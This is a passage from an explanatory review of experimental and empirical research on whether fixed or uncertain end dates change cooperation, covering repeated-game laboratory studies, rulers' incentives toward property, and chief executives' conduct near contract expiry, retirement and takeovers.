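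Across all rounds, Anderson and colleagues found significantly higher contributions when a die determined the end than when the end was fixed. But over the first five rounds, groups in the six-round game averaged 2.5 tokens and groups with the die averaged 2.6. Most of the overall difference therefore came from the drop in the final round of the fixed game.

By round 11, die rolls had ended the game for all but three groups, and those three might have been unusually generous. Anderson and colleagues checked this by comparing the groups that got past round 6 with those that didn't. In the first three rounds, the groups that lasted longer had contributed slightly less (2.53 tokens against 2.90), but the difference wasn't significant.

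When a die roll determined the ending, contributions dipped to 1.83 tokens in round 5 and then recovered. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some students expected the game to last about six rounds, defected just before then, and resumed contributing when it continued. Only six groups were still playing, so the dip may be due to chance, but it resembles the end-timing that Duffy and colleagues found among people who played against a computer.

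Two earlier public goods experiments, which Anderson and colleagues review, found less effect on average contributions. Tan and Wei compared a fixed game of ten rounds with a randomly ending game (δ = 0.9), in groups of five. Average contributions did not differ significantly, but they fell steeply near the end of the fixed game and not in the random one. Lugovskyy and co-authors compared a fixed game of five rounds with a randomly ending game (δ = 0.8), and had each participant play 15 matches. The type of ending made no significant difference overall, but in the groups of four that most resembled Anderson's, average contributions were higher with the random ending.

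In a trust game, one player can send money to another, who receives a larger sum and decides whether to return part of it or keep it all. Engle-Warnick and Slonim had pairs play the game either for exactly five rounds or with a 0.8 chance of continuing after each round (δ = 0.8), which also gives an expected length of five. Participants played twenty matches. Normann and Wallace report that the level of trust among inexperienced players didn't differ between the two endings. Anderson and colleagues report that trust was similar under both endings in early rounds, but significantly lower under the fixed ending in later rounds.

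In *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006) used players' moves to infer which strategies they were probably following. Almost every inferred strategy was a best reply to some strategy that the other players used. Dal Bó notes that in the games with a random end, players used trigger strategies, in which a breach of trust sets off a period of punishment. So at least some of the trust under a random end depended on the threat of retaliation that the theory describes.

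### What players learn from practice

In the first experiments on random endings, the chance of continuing (δ) made little difference. Roth and Murnighan reported in 1978 that first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% when δ went from 0.105 to 0.895. In their second experiment, published in 1983, first-round cooperation was 18% at the lowest δ, 37% at δ = ½ and 29% at the highest. Their participants played against a preset strategy, with only one match for each value of δ.

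*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) attributes the weak effect to this lack of practice. It pools data from 15 later papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, to estimate how often people would have cooperated in the first round of the 1978 game if they had played it many times.

| Match | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 |
| --- | --- | --- |
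| 1st | 49% | 62% |
| 7th | 30% | 69% |
| 15th | 20% | 81% |

With practice, people learn to defect in games that will probably end at once and to cooperate in games that will probably continue. These estimates compare short games with long ones, all with random ends, so they are only indirect evidence about fixed ends. But according to Anderson and colleagues, Dal Bó and Fréchette also conclude in the 2018 version of the survey that cooperation is generally higher with a random end than with a fixed one, and that the difference grows as people play more.

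The gap between random and fixed endings also grew with experience among Dal Bó's students. In their first match, counting all rounds, they cooperated 40% of the time with δ at ¾ and 32% of the time in the four-round game. By the tenth match, they cooperated 46% and 21% of the time. Economics students, who are the most likely to have studied backward induction, cooperated less than the others when the end was fixed, but not significantly less when a die roll decided whether the game continued.

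Players' recent experience also affects how much they cooperate. In Dal Bó's games with δ at ½, students who had just played one-round games cooperated 15.3% of the time, while those who had just played games with δ at ¾ cooperated 38.0% of the time. Mengel and co-authors, whose work Anderson and colleagues describe, found that people cooperate more if their earlier matches happened to run long. A few early rolls of the die can therefore shift the results of a whole session, which is another reason small experiments with random endings produce different results.

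### How cooperation before a fixed end wears away

If people learned backward induction quickly, cooperation would soon disappear in games with a fixed end, and games with a random end would produce far more of it. Researchers disputed for decades whether people learn backward induction at all, because practice led players to defect sooner in some experiments and later in others.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran their own, in which students at New York University played 20 or 30 matches, each with a fixed end. They found that beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most players adopt a threshold strategy. They cooperate until a chosen round, provided their partner does too, and defect from then on. In the new experiment, the share of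 play that fitted such a strategy rose from 60% in the first match to 85% in the last.

Once players use threshold strategies, the round in which they plan to start defecting slowly moves earlier, because each player gains by defecting one round before her partner. In the longer and more profitable of Embrey and colleagues' games, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten matches played.

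The first kind of learning raises cooperation in the early rounds, because players stop defecting by mistake or as an experiment. The second lowers cooperation in the late rounds. Earlier experiments gave players only a few matches. Over those matches, the early gain usually outweighed the late loss in games of eight or ten rounds, so players seemed to be learning to cooperate. In games of two or four rounds, they seemed to be learning to defect.

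Embrey and colleagues also explain why longer fixed games start out more cooperative. They apply the measure of confidence in a partner, used earlier for random ends, to fixed ones. In a fixed game of H rounds, the confidence needed is

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g),

where g is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and ℓ is what she loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are measured in units of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used so far, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so a four-round game requires a confidence of 20%.

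A random end with δ = ¾ also requires 20%. The two figures are always equal when the expected lengths are equal, so a player who considers only grim trigger and constant defection faces the same choice in round 1 under either ending. A fixed end adds a third option, which is to cooperate for a while and defect before the partner does. This option matters most late in the game, which is consistent with the experimental results. The ending made a smaller difference in Dal Bó's first round than in his fourth, and Anderson and colleagues detected no difference at the start of their games.

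Embrey and colleagues tested whether length matters in any other way by combining two game lengths with two sets of payoffs, one of which made cooperation riskier. They chose the numbers so that cooperating would require equal confidence in the other player in the short game with the safer payoffs and the long game with the riskier ones.

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1, matches 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, matches 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, matches 16–30 |
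| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard payoffs, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard payoffs, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy payoffs, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy payoffs, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Students in the two middle games cooperated about equally at first, although one group had twice as many rounds to reason back through. People therefore seem to cooperate in long fixed games mainly because there is more to gain, rather than because backward induction over eight rounds is too hard. The last column is nearly constant because almost all practised players defect in a known last round, however cooperatively the game began.

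Thirty matches are too few to show where this process ends. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 matches. In the long game with easy payoffs, the simulated players still cooperated in early rounds after 1,000 matches, although their cooperation was slowly declining. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. Real players may keep cooperating longer than simulated ones. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) found that about 40% of participants did not start defecting any earlier over a month of daily play.

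### The last rounds and the whole relationship

The weak version of the claim, that an uncertain end removes the sharp final drop in cooperation, has solid support. The drop occurred before fixed ends in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and public goods games, in groups of different sizes and with 4 to 22 rounds, but no comparable drop occurred before random ends. Researchers still debate whether people defect in a known last round because their partner can no longer retaliate or because they expect their partner to defect. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* reports an experiment designed to separate these two explanations.

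The experiments give little sign that players who didn't know the end defected earlier out of nervousness. Dal Bó's students cooperated more in every round when a die decided the end, and the groups that Anderson and colleagues studied contributed about as much at the start whether the end was fixed or random. The occasional dip when players guess that the game is about to end seems small compared with the final drop when they know it is.

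The strong version, that an uncertain end raises cooperation over the whole relationship, holds under narrower conditions. It is well supported for short games between practised players. In Dal Bó's experiment, cooperation over the first four rounds averaged 40% when a die decided the end and 21% when the end was fixed. In a single long game between beginners, an uncertain end would most likely raise average cooperation slightly, mostly through the last few rounds. Normann and Wallace's results are compatible with that, but their sample was far too small to confirm it. In the example of a 30-point drop over three rounds out of 22, the average changes by only about 4 points, and detecting that difference would take more than 1,000 pairs under each rule.

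With practice, the strong version holds under more conditions, because players treat a longer period as the end. In the long game with easy payoffs, 88% of experienced players cooperated in the first of eight rounds, but over all eight rounds they cooperated only 55% of the time. A random end could hardly raise cooperation in the first round, but it might prevent much of the later decline. A consultant who takes one six-month contract after another gets this kind of practice with fixed ends. An employee retires only once, so in her final months she may behave more like a beginner in a first match than an expert in a thirtieth.

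How fast players can respond also matters. When they can change their moves almost continuously, a fixed end has produced at least as much cooperation as a random one.

In all of these comparisons, the researchers imposed the ending rule. Researchers at Nankai University in Tianjin registered an experiment, *Endogenous Horizon Information Choices in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which participants choose whether to learn how long the game will last. It was planned for September 2025 to June 2026. In theory, lasting cooperation remains possible for players who decline the information, because for them the game has no known end. If partners can see each other's choices, asking for the date could itself harm cooperation, because someone who wants to know when the game ends may be planning to defect just before it does.

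## When an uncertain end makes conduct worse

People sometimes cooperate less when the end date is uncertain than when they know it. The clearest laboratory example comes from games in which players can respond to a defection almost immediately.

### Games without rounds

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for exactly 60 seconds, with the remaining time shown on the screen. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and their points built up continuously. Under most of the payoff schemes tested, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When Friedman and Oprea divided the same 60 seconds into eight rounds, pairs cooperated less than half as much. With 60 one-second rounds, cooperation came close to the continuous level.

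A known end does little harm in such games because the second player to defect loses little. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who plans to cooperate until just before the last round ends up at most 3 points short of perfect timing if her partner defects sooner. Those 3 points are a quarter of what full cooperation earns in a four-round game, but less than 2% in a 60-round game. She loses more by ending cooperation too early, because she gives up 2 points for every round of cooperation she forgoes.

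Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) compared fixed and random ends in a continuous-time prisoner's dilemma in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*. Their 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could switch between cooperating and defecting six or seven times a second by touching a screen. Each played 23 matches, always with a new partner. Two cooperators each earned 1 point a second, and two defectors earned nothing. If only one player defected, she gained 2 points a second and her partner lost 2.

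Some groups played for exactly 20 or 60 seconds. In others, a random draw every 0.16 seconds decided whether the game went on, which gave average lengths of about 20 or 60 seconds. The instructions for the shorter game compared each draw to picking a ball from a box of 1,000, 8 of which would end the game.

| Ending | Mean cooperation | Median cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 20 seconds | 63.3% | 79.2% |
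| Random, 20 seconds on average | 52.3% | 47.0% |
| Fixed, 60 seconds | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Random, 60 seconds on average | 66.9% | 84.8% |

In the long games, it made no real difference whether the end was fixed or uncertain. In the short ones, players with a fixed end cooperated 11 points more than those with an uncertain end. Dal Bó found the opposite in short games with separate rounds.

Cooperation still dropped in the last seconds before a fixed end, but the drop came later with practice. In the 60-second games, pairs stopped cooperating an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six matches and 7.1 seconds before it in their last five. In the 20-second games, the average fell from 7.4 seconds to 3.8. In the games with rounds that Embrey and colleagues studied, practice made the drop come earlier. Players in the timed games also became quicker to retaliate, but the drop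 still came later with practice after Bigoni and colleagues allowed for reaction time. They suggest that cooperation doesn't unravel in continuous time because there is no last round to reason back from.

Few jobs let partners watch each other this closely. Bigoni and colleagues mention carrying a heavy object together and rowing a boat, where each person notices immediately if the other stops trying. Firms that post their prices publicly can also monitor each other closely, although their cooperation harms customers. Two ferry companies on the English Channel raised their prices substantially as the opening of the Channel Tunnel approached, even though the tunnel threatened to take most of their business. A firm reasoning backward from the opening date would have undercut its rival instead.

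### Why short random games teach slowly

Standard theory doesn't explain why players cooperated less when the end was random. If players take a second to react, the payoffs in Bologna can support cooperation in any random game with an expected length of more than 2 seconds, and a 20-second game is well above that.

Bigoni and colleagues' explanation is that players in the short random games took longer to learn that cooperation is profitable. In all four versions, many players at first defected in every round, but stopped doing so with practice. In the last five matches, always-defect strategies still accounted for about 15% of play in the short random games, compared with 1% to 7% in the other three versions.

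A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 points a second until her partner reacts, and nothing after that. In the short random games, partners took about 1.6 seconds to react, so defecting earned about 3.2 points. If both players keep cooperating, she earns 1 point a second, or 20 points in a 20-second game. Defecting therefore earns more only if the game stops within 3.2 seconds. With a constant hazard, that happens in about 15% of games that average 20 seconds and about 5% of those that average 60, but never in games fixed at 20 seconds.

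Bigoni and colleagues also calculated how many points per second a defector earns, on average, against someone who starts by cooperating. A defector earns 0.14 points in the short fixed game and 0.48 in the short random one, while cooperating earns 1 point. Cooperating still earns more than defecting under a random end, but the advantage looks smaller than under a fixed one.

That average gives a game of two seconds as much weight as a game of two minutes. In total points, a defector makes about 3 per game against a cooperator under either ending, while two cooperators make about 20 each. The random end therefore left the incentive almost unchanged but made it harder to notice.

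Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe a similar difficulty in games played in rounds. They cite an experiment in which cooperating earned more than the alternatives only if the game lasted longer than seven rounds. Under the usual random ending, only 13% of games would last that long, so someone who played ten games might see just one in which cooperating earned more.

A random end makes a game's length both variable and unpredictable. To separate these effects, Bigoni and colleagues ran an extra treatment with the same sequence of lengths as the short random games, but told players each game's length before it began. Average cooperation was 57.1%, about midway between 52.3% in the random games and 63.3% in the fixed ones.

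In these raw averages, unpredictability accounts for 4.8 points of the 11-point gap and variation in length for the other 6.2. After adjustment for participants' personal characteristics, unpredictability accounts for 7.0 points and variation for 4.6. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that unpredictability mattered more. But each treatment had only two sessions, and the ranking depends on the adjustment, so it seems safer to say that both mattered.

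Players who knew the game's length were also more likely to begin by cooperating when the game was longer. Players facing a random end can't adjust like this, and have to treat a game that will last two minutes the same as one that will last two seconds.

### The luck of the early games

Chance may have widened the gap. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, noticed that in Bigoni and colleagues' sessions with short games of random length, the early games happened to be unusually short, which tends to lower cooperation later. Half of all games were expected to last at least 13.9 seconds, but 81% of those in the first third of the sessions were shorter.

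They repeated the experiment with the same sequence of game lengths, and then with a mirrored sequence in which long games replaced short ones and vice versa. In another version, they drew a separate length for each pair instead of one for the whole room.

| Ending | Median length, first third of games | Mean cooperation | Cooperation at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 20 seconds | 20.0 seconds | 54.0% | 74.0% |
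| Random, original lengths | 8.5 seconds | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| Random, mirrored lengths | 21.7 seconds | 50.9% | 73.4% |
| Random, separate length for each pair | 13.5 seconds | 47.4% | 61.2% |

With the original lengths, the fixed end again produced more cooperation, by 14.5 points. The gap shrank to 3.1 points with the mirrored lengths and was no longer statistically significant.

The version with separate draws gives the best estimate of the effect of a random end, because it used 96 different sequences and so depends least on which ones happened to be drawn. The gap in mean cooperation in that version was 6.6 points, which wasn't significant either, but the gap at the start of each game was about 13 points and was significant. An uncertain end therefore probably reduced cooperation in these fast games, though by less than half as much as it appeared to with the original lengths.

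The same effect appears in ordinary games with rounds. Mengel and colleagues analysed 103 sessions from earlier experiments in which games ended at random. In sessions where more than two thirds of the early games lasted at least the median length, players later cooperated in about 46% of first rounds, compared with 32% in the other sessions. Early games influenced later conduct at least as much as recent ones did, and the effect was still visible in sessions of more than 70 games.

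Whether the early random-length games happen to be short or long can reverse the comparison between random and fixed ends. Lugovskyy and co-authors' public goods experiment, which found no consistent difference between the two, used three sequences of random lengths. Mengel and colleagues split the results by sequence. When the early random games had been short, people cooperated less than under the fixed end in all four versions of the game, but when the early games had been long, they cooperated more in three of the four. Several of these differences were not statistically significant.

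Mengel and colleagues expect similar differences outside the laboratory, between people from high-turnover workplaces and people from low-turnover ones. Someone whose first three jobs ended within months may treat the fourth as temporary, even if it is secure. If her employer gives no end date, she has to judge from that experience how long the job will last. With a two-year contract, she could at least expect it to last two years.

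### Guessing when the end is due

In Duffy and colleagues' game against a computer, defecting gained a player 45 points immediately but lost her 45 in every later round. When the chance of another round was always 85% (δ = 0.85), defecting lost her a net 210 points on average, whether she did it in round 1 or round 20.

Many participants tried to guess which round would be last anyway. In the main student group, 78% switched from cooperation to lasting defection in at least one game. They did so in 10% of games in the first half of the session and 14% in the second half. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffy and colleagues called this sniping, after bidding at the last moment in online auctions.

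They later ran sessions with longer games and published the full record of one student who behaved this way. The table shows when that student first defected in games that had δ above the threshold and lasted long enough.

| δ | Expected length in rounds | Round of first defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 6 or 7 |

The student seems to have worked out how long a game should last on average and treated that as its end date. Memory of earlier games can't be the main reason, because the pattern already held in the first game at each δ.

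The first game at δ = 0.85 happened to last six rounds, so defecting in round 6 earned the student 45 extra points. The next long game at that δ lasted 15 rounds. The student again defected in round 6 and finished with 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

Luck of this kind may help explain why guessing became more common with practice. In the main student group, where most games were short, 17% of participants didn't follow the best plan but earned at least as much as it would have brought them. In the sessions with longer games, nobody beat the best plan.

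Carelessness alone doesn't explain why students tried to guess when the game would end. After allowing for differences in δ, cooperation fell 28 points from round 1 to round 4 among students who scored above the median on a test of reflective thinking, compared with 10 points among the others. However, Duffy and colleagues found no clear link between a student's score and the number of games in which she tried to time the end.

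Wrongly guessing that a relationship is about to end can do more damage than defecting just before a known end. If two people cooperate until a known final round and then defect, they spoil one round. If the relationship lasts 15 rounds but one of them defects in round 6, expecting it to end, and the other retaliates in every round after that, they spoil ten rounds.

Guessing may also do more harm between people than against a computer. The computer did not anticipate defection, whereas a human partner might, and could then defect first. But a human partner might also forgive a wrong guess, which the computer was programmed never to do.

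Outside the laboratory, people often have some basis for guessing when something will end. An ageing machine becomes more likely to fail each year, and a football manager becomes more likely to be dismissed as a losing run continues. People used to such cases may also expect the end to become more likely in situations where its probability is constant. A chief executive who has outlasted most of her predecessors might start to behave as though she were in her last year, even if her board is no more likely to replace her than before.

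### When the end is too likely

An uncertain end can make conduct worse even when players know the hazard, understand it and never try to guess the last round. This can happen if the hazard is so high that δ is below the threshold (0.5 with the usual payoffs) from the start.

If the players in a fixed game of 20 rounds cooperate for 17 rounds and defect in the last three, much as people tend to do in long games, each earns 17 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 54 points. When the end is random and δ is 0.3, a game lasts 1.4 rounds on average, so a player needs about 14 games, each with a new partner, to fill 20 rounds. If everyone defects throughout, she earns 20 points. The last row of the table adds a random end with a low hazard, under which both players always cooperate.

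| Ending | Average rounds per partner | Rounds with cooperation | Points over 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 20 rounds | 20 | 85% | 54 |
| Random, δ = 0.3 | 1.4 | 0% | 20 |
| Random, δ = 0.9 | 10 | 100% | 60 |

With δ at 0.3, cooperation does not drop suddenly at the end, because there was none from the start. Someone who looked only for a final drop would wrongly conclude that the uncertain end had solved the problem.

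Most of the harm in this example occurs because the relationships are short. In theory, a fixed game of one or two rounds would do no better, and such games produced little cooperation in Dal Bó's experiment. The example is a reason not to make long relationships insecure in order to hide their end, but it gives no reason to announce the end date of a relationship that will be very short anyway. If an employer replaced 20-month contracts with a 70% chance of dismissal every month, employees would behave badly throughout their employment instead of only in the last quarter.

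People don't follow the calculation strictly. In Duffy and colleagues' main experiment, more than half of participants cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.4, and 26% of the online group still did so at δ = 0.1. Conduct therefore seems to worsen gradually as the hazard rises, rather than collapsing suddenly at the threshold.

In theory, taking turns would be barely worthwhile at δ = 0.3, but the player who gave way first would need a lot of trust in a partner she had just met.

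Whether a hazard is too high to sustain cooperation depends on how often the partners deal with each other. If an employee has a 70% chance of losing her job within a year, spread evenly over the year, the chance in any one week is only about 2%. For colleagues who help each other every week, δ is therefore about 0.98, which is more than enough for cooperation. For a task whose results appear only after a year, δ is 0.3. Job insecurity should therefore do the most harm to work with distant results, such as training a junior colleague or keeping good records, and much less to everyday courtesy.

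### Rulers and owners who may lose everything

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson described the same problem in governments. He argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a selfish reason to protect property, because a richer population will pay more tax later. A ruler who may soon be overthrown gains more by confiscating any property worth more than the tax it would bring in before the reign ends.

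Suppose a ruler can collect 10 a year in tax from a mill, or seize the mill and sell it for 60. If she knows she will rule for exactly five years, she collects the most by taxing the mill for four years and seizing it in the fifth, for a total of 100.

Now suppose she has a one-in-five chance of being overthrown each year. Her expected reign is still five years. But if she waits a year, she gains 10 in tax and runs a one-in-five risk of losing the 60, an expected loss of 12, so she seizes the mill at once. With a known end, she could put off the seizure without risk. Because the expected reign is the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the uncertainty.

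But if the owner knew that the ruler would seize the mill in the fifth year, he might stop repairing it in the fourth, which would give her a reason to seize it sooner. A known date protects the mill only to the extent that the owner doesn't look ahead or can't act on what he expects.

In 1996, Olson and his co-authors Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer and Stephen Knack tested the argument by comparing countries. Their measures of the security of property and contracts included risk ratings produced for international investors and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks instead of in cash. Property and contracts tended to be more secure the longer an autocrat had been in power. In democracies, security rose with the age of the democratic system, which suggests that lasting institutions can protect property and contracts even when no single ruler stays in power for long.

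These results fit Olson's argument but don't prove it. Years already served are an imperfect measure of years still to come, especially for an old ruler. The cause could also run in the other direction, since protecting property may help a ruler stay in power longer.

Owners also face an uncertain end when they may lose what they own. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Bohn and Deacon (1997) defined insecure ownership as a positive chance that someone will confiscate an asset or its future returns. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so Bohn and Deacon examined how a country's type of government and its political violence or instability were related to investment across the economy, and turned the result into an index of ownership security. They then used the index to explain how countries used their forests and oil.

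Countries with less secure ownership had less forest cover, as one would expect, since owners who fear losing their trees gain by felling them now and have little reason to replant. For oil, however, less secure ownership went with slower exploration and, contrary to the usual expectation, slower extraction.

Bohn and Deacon's explanation is that pumping oil takes a lot of capital. An owner who fears confiscation wants to get the oil out quickly, but she must first pay for wells and equipment, which she might also lose. Felling trees needs much less investment, so the wish to take the resource early outweighs the fear of losing that investment.

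The index is built from political conditions, so it may also reflect other effects of unstable government. A civil war can destroy forests or stop drilling regardless of what owners believe about confiscation. The contrast between oil and timber is harder to explain by such effects, but an unstable government might also be worse at policing forests than oil fields.

*Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources* (Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini, 2012) offers a theoretical explanation for such mixed evidence when several firms share a resource. In its model, the government may expropriate some of the firms, and none of them knows in advance which. Each firm therefore has a reason to extract more now, in case it loses access. But a firm that keeps its access will have fewer rivals, which is a reason to leave some of the resource for later.

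The distinction between quick and slow gains probably also applies to misconduct at work. An employee who could lose her job in any week has a strong reason to take whatever she can take quickly, such as a client list. She has less reason to start a fraud that takes a year to prepare, because she might be gone before it brought in any money.

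## Retirement ages, term limits and contract expiry compared with open-ended tenure

Executives, politicians and judges hold office under many kinds of end date, so researchers can compare conduct under each. These comparisons isolate the effect of certainty less well than the laboratory ones, because when the certainty of the end date differs, the time left and how much conduct affects whether someone stays usually differ too.

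### Executives who are costly to dismiss

Many chief executives work without a contract that sets an end date. Gillan, Hartzell and Parrino (2009), in *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts*, found that fewer than half of S&P 500 chief executives had a comprehensive written employment agreement. Such agreements are more common, and last longer, where the relationship between executive and company looks less secure. Simply comparing executives with and without contracts would therefore mix the effect of the contract with the effect of the risks that led the executive to ask for one.

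A contract's end date doesn't settle when an executive will leave, because the company can renew the contract or pay to dismiss her early. *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking* (Cziraki and Xu, 2014) gives the example of John Mack, who signed a five-year contract with the bank Morgan Stanley in 2005. He earned $45 million in 2006, and dismissing him that year would have cost the bank more than $182 million. By 2009, at the same rate of pay, it would have cost $45 million. A contract like this makes dismissal unlikely in the early years but leaves open what happens later.

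*CEO Contractual Protection and Managerial Short-Termism* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) compared chief executives who had an employment or severance agreement with those who had neither. The protected executives were less likely to cut research spending to avoid reporting a fall in profit. They also did less real earnings management, which means changing how the company operates to make current results look better, for instance by putting off useful spending.

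In this comparison, the executives with less secure jobs behaved worse. A board that can't judge whether a research project is promising can still see a fall in profit, so an executive who fears for her job has a reason to hide the fall. The threat of dismissal can therefore worsen conduct the board can't see, even if it improves the conduct it does see.

Some of the protected executives had only a severance agreement, which promises a payment on dismissal but sets no end date, so a known end date is not a sound explanation for the better behaviour. The American Accounting Association, which published the study in one of its journals, reports that the effect was larger when severance pay was high relative to base salary and when the protection had longer to run. High severance pay reduces the executive's financial loss from dismissal, and longer protection delays the time when the company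 can dismiss her cheaply, but neither sets the date when she will leave.

Lenders seem to see a drawback in such protection. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CEO contractual protection and debt contracting*, found that loans to companies with protected chief executives contained more performance covenants (conditions on the borrower's results) and more clauses tying the interest rate to those results. Lenders may add these terms because protection weakens the threat of dismissal. But Gillan and colleagues' findings suggest that insecure companies are the ones that offer protection, so these companies may have been riskier borrowers to begin with.

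### Early and late in the same contract

Cziraki and Groen-Xu (2019), in *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts*, the published version of the study that describes Mack's contract, tracked each chief executive at the same company as the contract ran down, rather than comparing different people. Their data cover 3,954 fixed-term contracts, most often three years long, and exclude agreements that set no period. Because a renewal sets a new end date, an executive can be ten years into the job with four years left on her contract, so the researchers could separate the effect of time left from that of time served.

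In the 2014 version, each year closer to expiry raised the probability of departure by 21%. At that rate, an executive with a 10% chance of leaving in the first year of a five-year contract would have a chance of about 21% in the fifth. The published version adds that departures depended more on performance when the contract was close to expiring.

Cziraki and Xu found that executives took fewer risks as their departure became more likely. A rise of one standard deviation in the probability of departure was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the daily volatility of the company's shares, which averaged about 3%. Most of the fall came from lower investment. They found no sign that executives in danger of losing their jobs made risky bets to keep them, and little effect on profits or share returns.

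Executives clearly changed their behaviour as their contracts neared expiry, but it is less clear that shareholders lost by it. Cziraki and Groen-Xu's results are consistent with executives taking on fewer long-term projects whose value fluctuates before they pay off, and some of those projects may not have been worth doing. Liu and Xuan's research comes closer to measuring misconduct. They found that, near contract expiry and renewal dates, managers were more likely to make their results look better than they were and less likely to release bad news.

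Companies might choose the length of a contract to match their investment plans, so that it expires when the planned spending ends. To check this, Cziraki and Xu predicted the length of each executive's next contract from her earlier ones, which later investment plans couldn't have influenced. The predicted lengths gave similar results to the actual ones.

In the last year of a renewable contract, the board is still deciding whether to keep the executive, so that year is very different from the last round of a laboratory game. The executive has more reason than ever to impress the board, and hiding bad news is one way to do that. A contract that runs until the executive retires would be a closer match, but only 28 of the 3,954 contracts mentioned an age, usually 65, which is too few for a separate comparison.

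### Retirement at 65 and the sale of the company

A takeover often ends the career of the acquired company's chief executive. Suppose she earns $3 million a year, plans to retire at 65 and would receive $6 million if a buyer dismissed her. At 60, a sale would cost her $15 million in pay, so she has good reason to fight it. At 63 she would break even, and at 64 she would gain $3 million. Near retirement, she might accept a price too low for the shareholders.

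Jenter and Lewellen (2011), in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, tested whether companies with a chief executive near retirement receive more takeover bids than companies with younger chief executives. They took 65 as the likely retirement age because a disproportionate share of workers, including chief executives, retire then. Retirement at 65 is customary but only sometimes required, so the end date is an informed guess.

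Jenter and Lewellen studied 5,537 public American companies from 1992 to 2008. A company had about a 4% chance per year of receiving a takeover bid if its chief executive was under 65, and about a 6% chance if its chief executive was of retirement age. The increase came abruptly at 65. That is surprising because severance payments vary, so the calculation above would lead some executives to welcome a sale at 61 and others at 64. Perhaps few of them think about retirement in that way until they reach the customary age.

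The published version of *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* reports that the peak came at a younger age during the merger wave of the late 1990s, in the group just below 64 to 66. It suggests that merging had become so rewarding that executives sold sooner. In the example, doubling the payment to $12 million would lower her break-even age from 63 to 61. The published version also found a weaker effect at better governed companies, which suggests that a good board can restrain an executive who is about to leave.

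*Eyes on the prize* (Clout, Ghannam and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that companies with chief executives aged 64 to 66 are more likely to receive successful takeover offers. It found the same for companies where more of the independent directors had reached retirement age. Those directors are supposed to stop a departing executive from selling the company too cheaply, but they may be about to leave as well.

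A higher chance of a bid does not prove misconduct, because younger executives may be failing their shareholders by resisting good offers in order to keep their jobs. In that case, the approach of retirement removes a bad incentive. A lower price would show harm. Jenter and Lewellen's 2011 version found significantly lower premiums over the share price when the chief executive was older than 65, but according to Eckbo, Norli and Thorburn (2026), in *Who Initiates Takeovers?*, the 2015 version found similar premiums for retirement-age and younger executives.

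Eckbo and colleagues also question who is responding to the executive's age. They read the official filings for takeover bids made between 1996 and 2016 and could tell who had started the process in 4,636 of them. Companies put themselves up for sale in 43% of these cases, bidders made the first move in 45%, and the two sides acted jointly in the rest. Often this isn't clear from the public announcement. The board of Pan Pacific Retail Properties, for example, told its bank to sound out three buyers before negotiating what appeared to be an ordinary friendly merger with one of them, the property company Kimco.

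Researchers compared each company that was up for sale with five others of similar size in the same industry. Executives aged 64 to 66 had 33% lower odds of starting a sale than those aged 54 to 58. If executives were selling companies for a payout before they retired, the older group should have had higher odds. The 33% difference is not statistically significant, but the data rule out an increase in the odds of more than about 12%. Executives aged 53 or younger had 27% lower odds than the 54-to-58 group, as one would expect of people with long careers to lose.

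The odds that a bidder approached a company were 35% higher when its chief executive was 59 to 63. Eckbo and colleagues suggest that such executives resist less, and that their boards have not yet begun to plan a succession or a sale that could attract rival buyers. The odds were also about 30% higher when the chief executive was 64 to 66, but that estimate was not significant because the group was smaller. The two estimates are too close to show whether bidders prefer executives just before retirement age or older executives in general.

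This evidence is incomplete because a company's failed search for a buyer leaves no filing. Executives near retirement could have started many sales that failed. But unless their attempts failed unusually often, it is more likely that outsiders take advantage of a predictable departure. Bidders have no such date to plan around when the board might replace an executive at any time. Two-player laboratory games omit this drawback of a known end date because they include no third party who could learn the date.

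Eckbo and colleagues' figures on pay fit the idea that people behave differently while they still have something to lose. Chief executives whose companies started the sale held an average of $1.4 million in unvested shares and options, which they could not yet cash in, compared with $2.9 million for those whose companies were approached by a bidder. Both groups held almost the same amount of equity they could already cash in, nearly $40 million. The unvested equity may have given chief executives a reason to keep their companies independent, but boards that wanted independence may also have chosen to pay this way.

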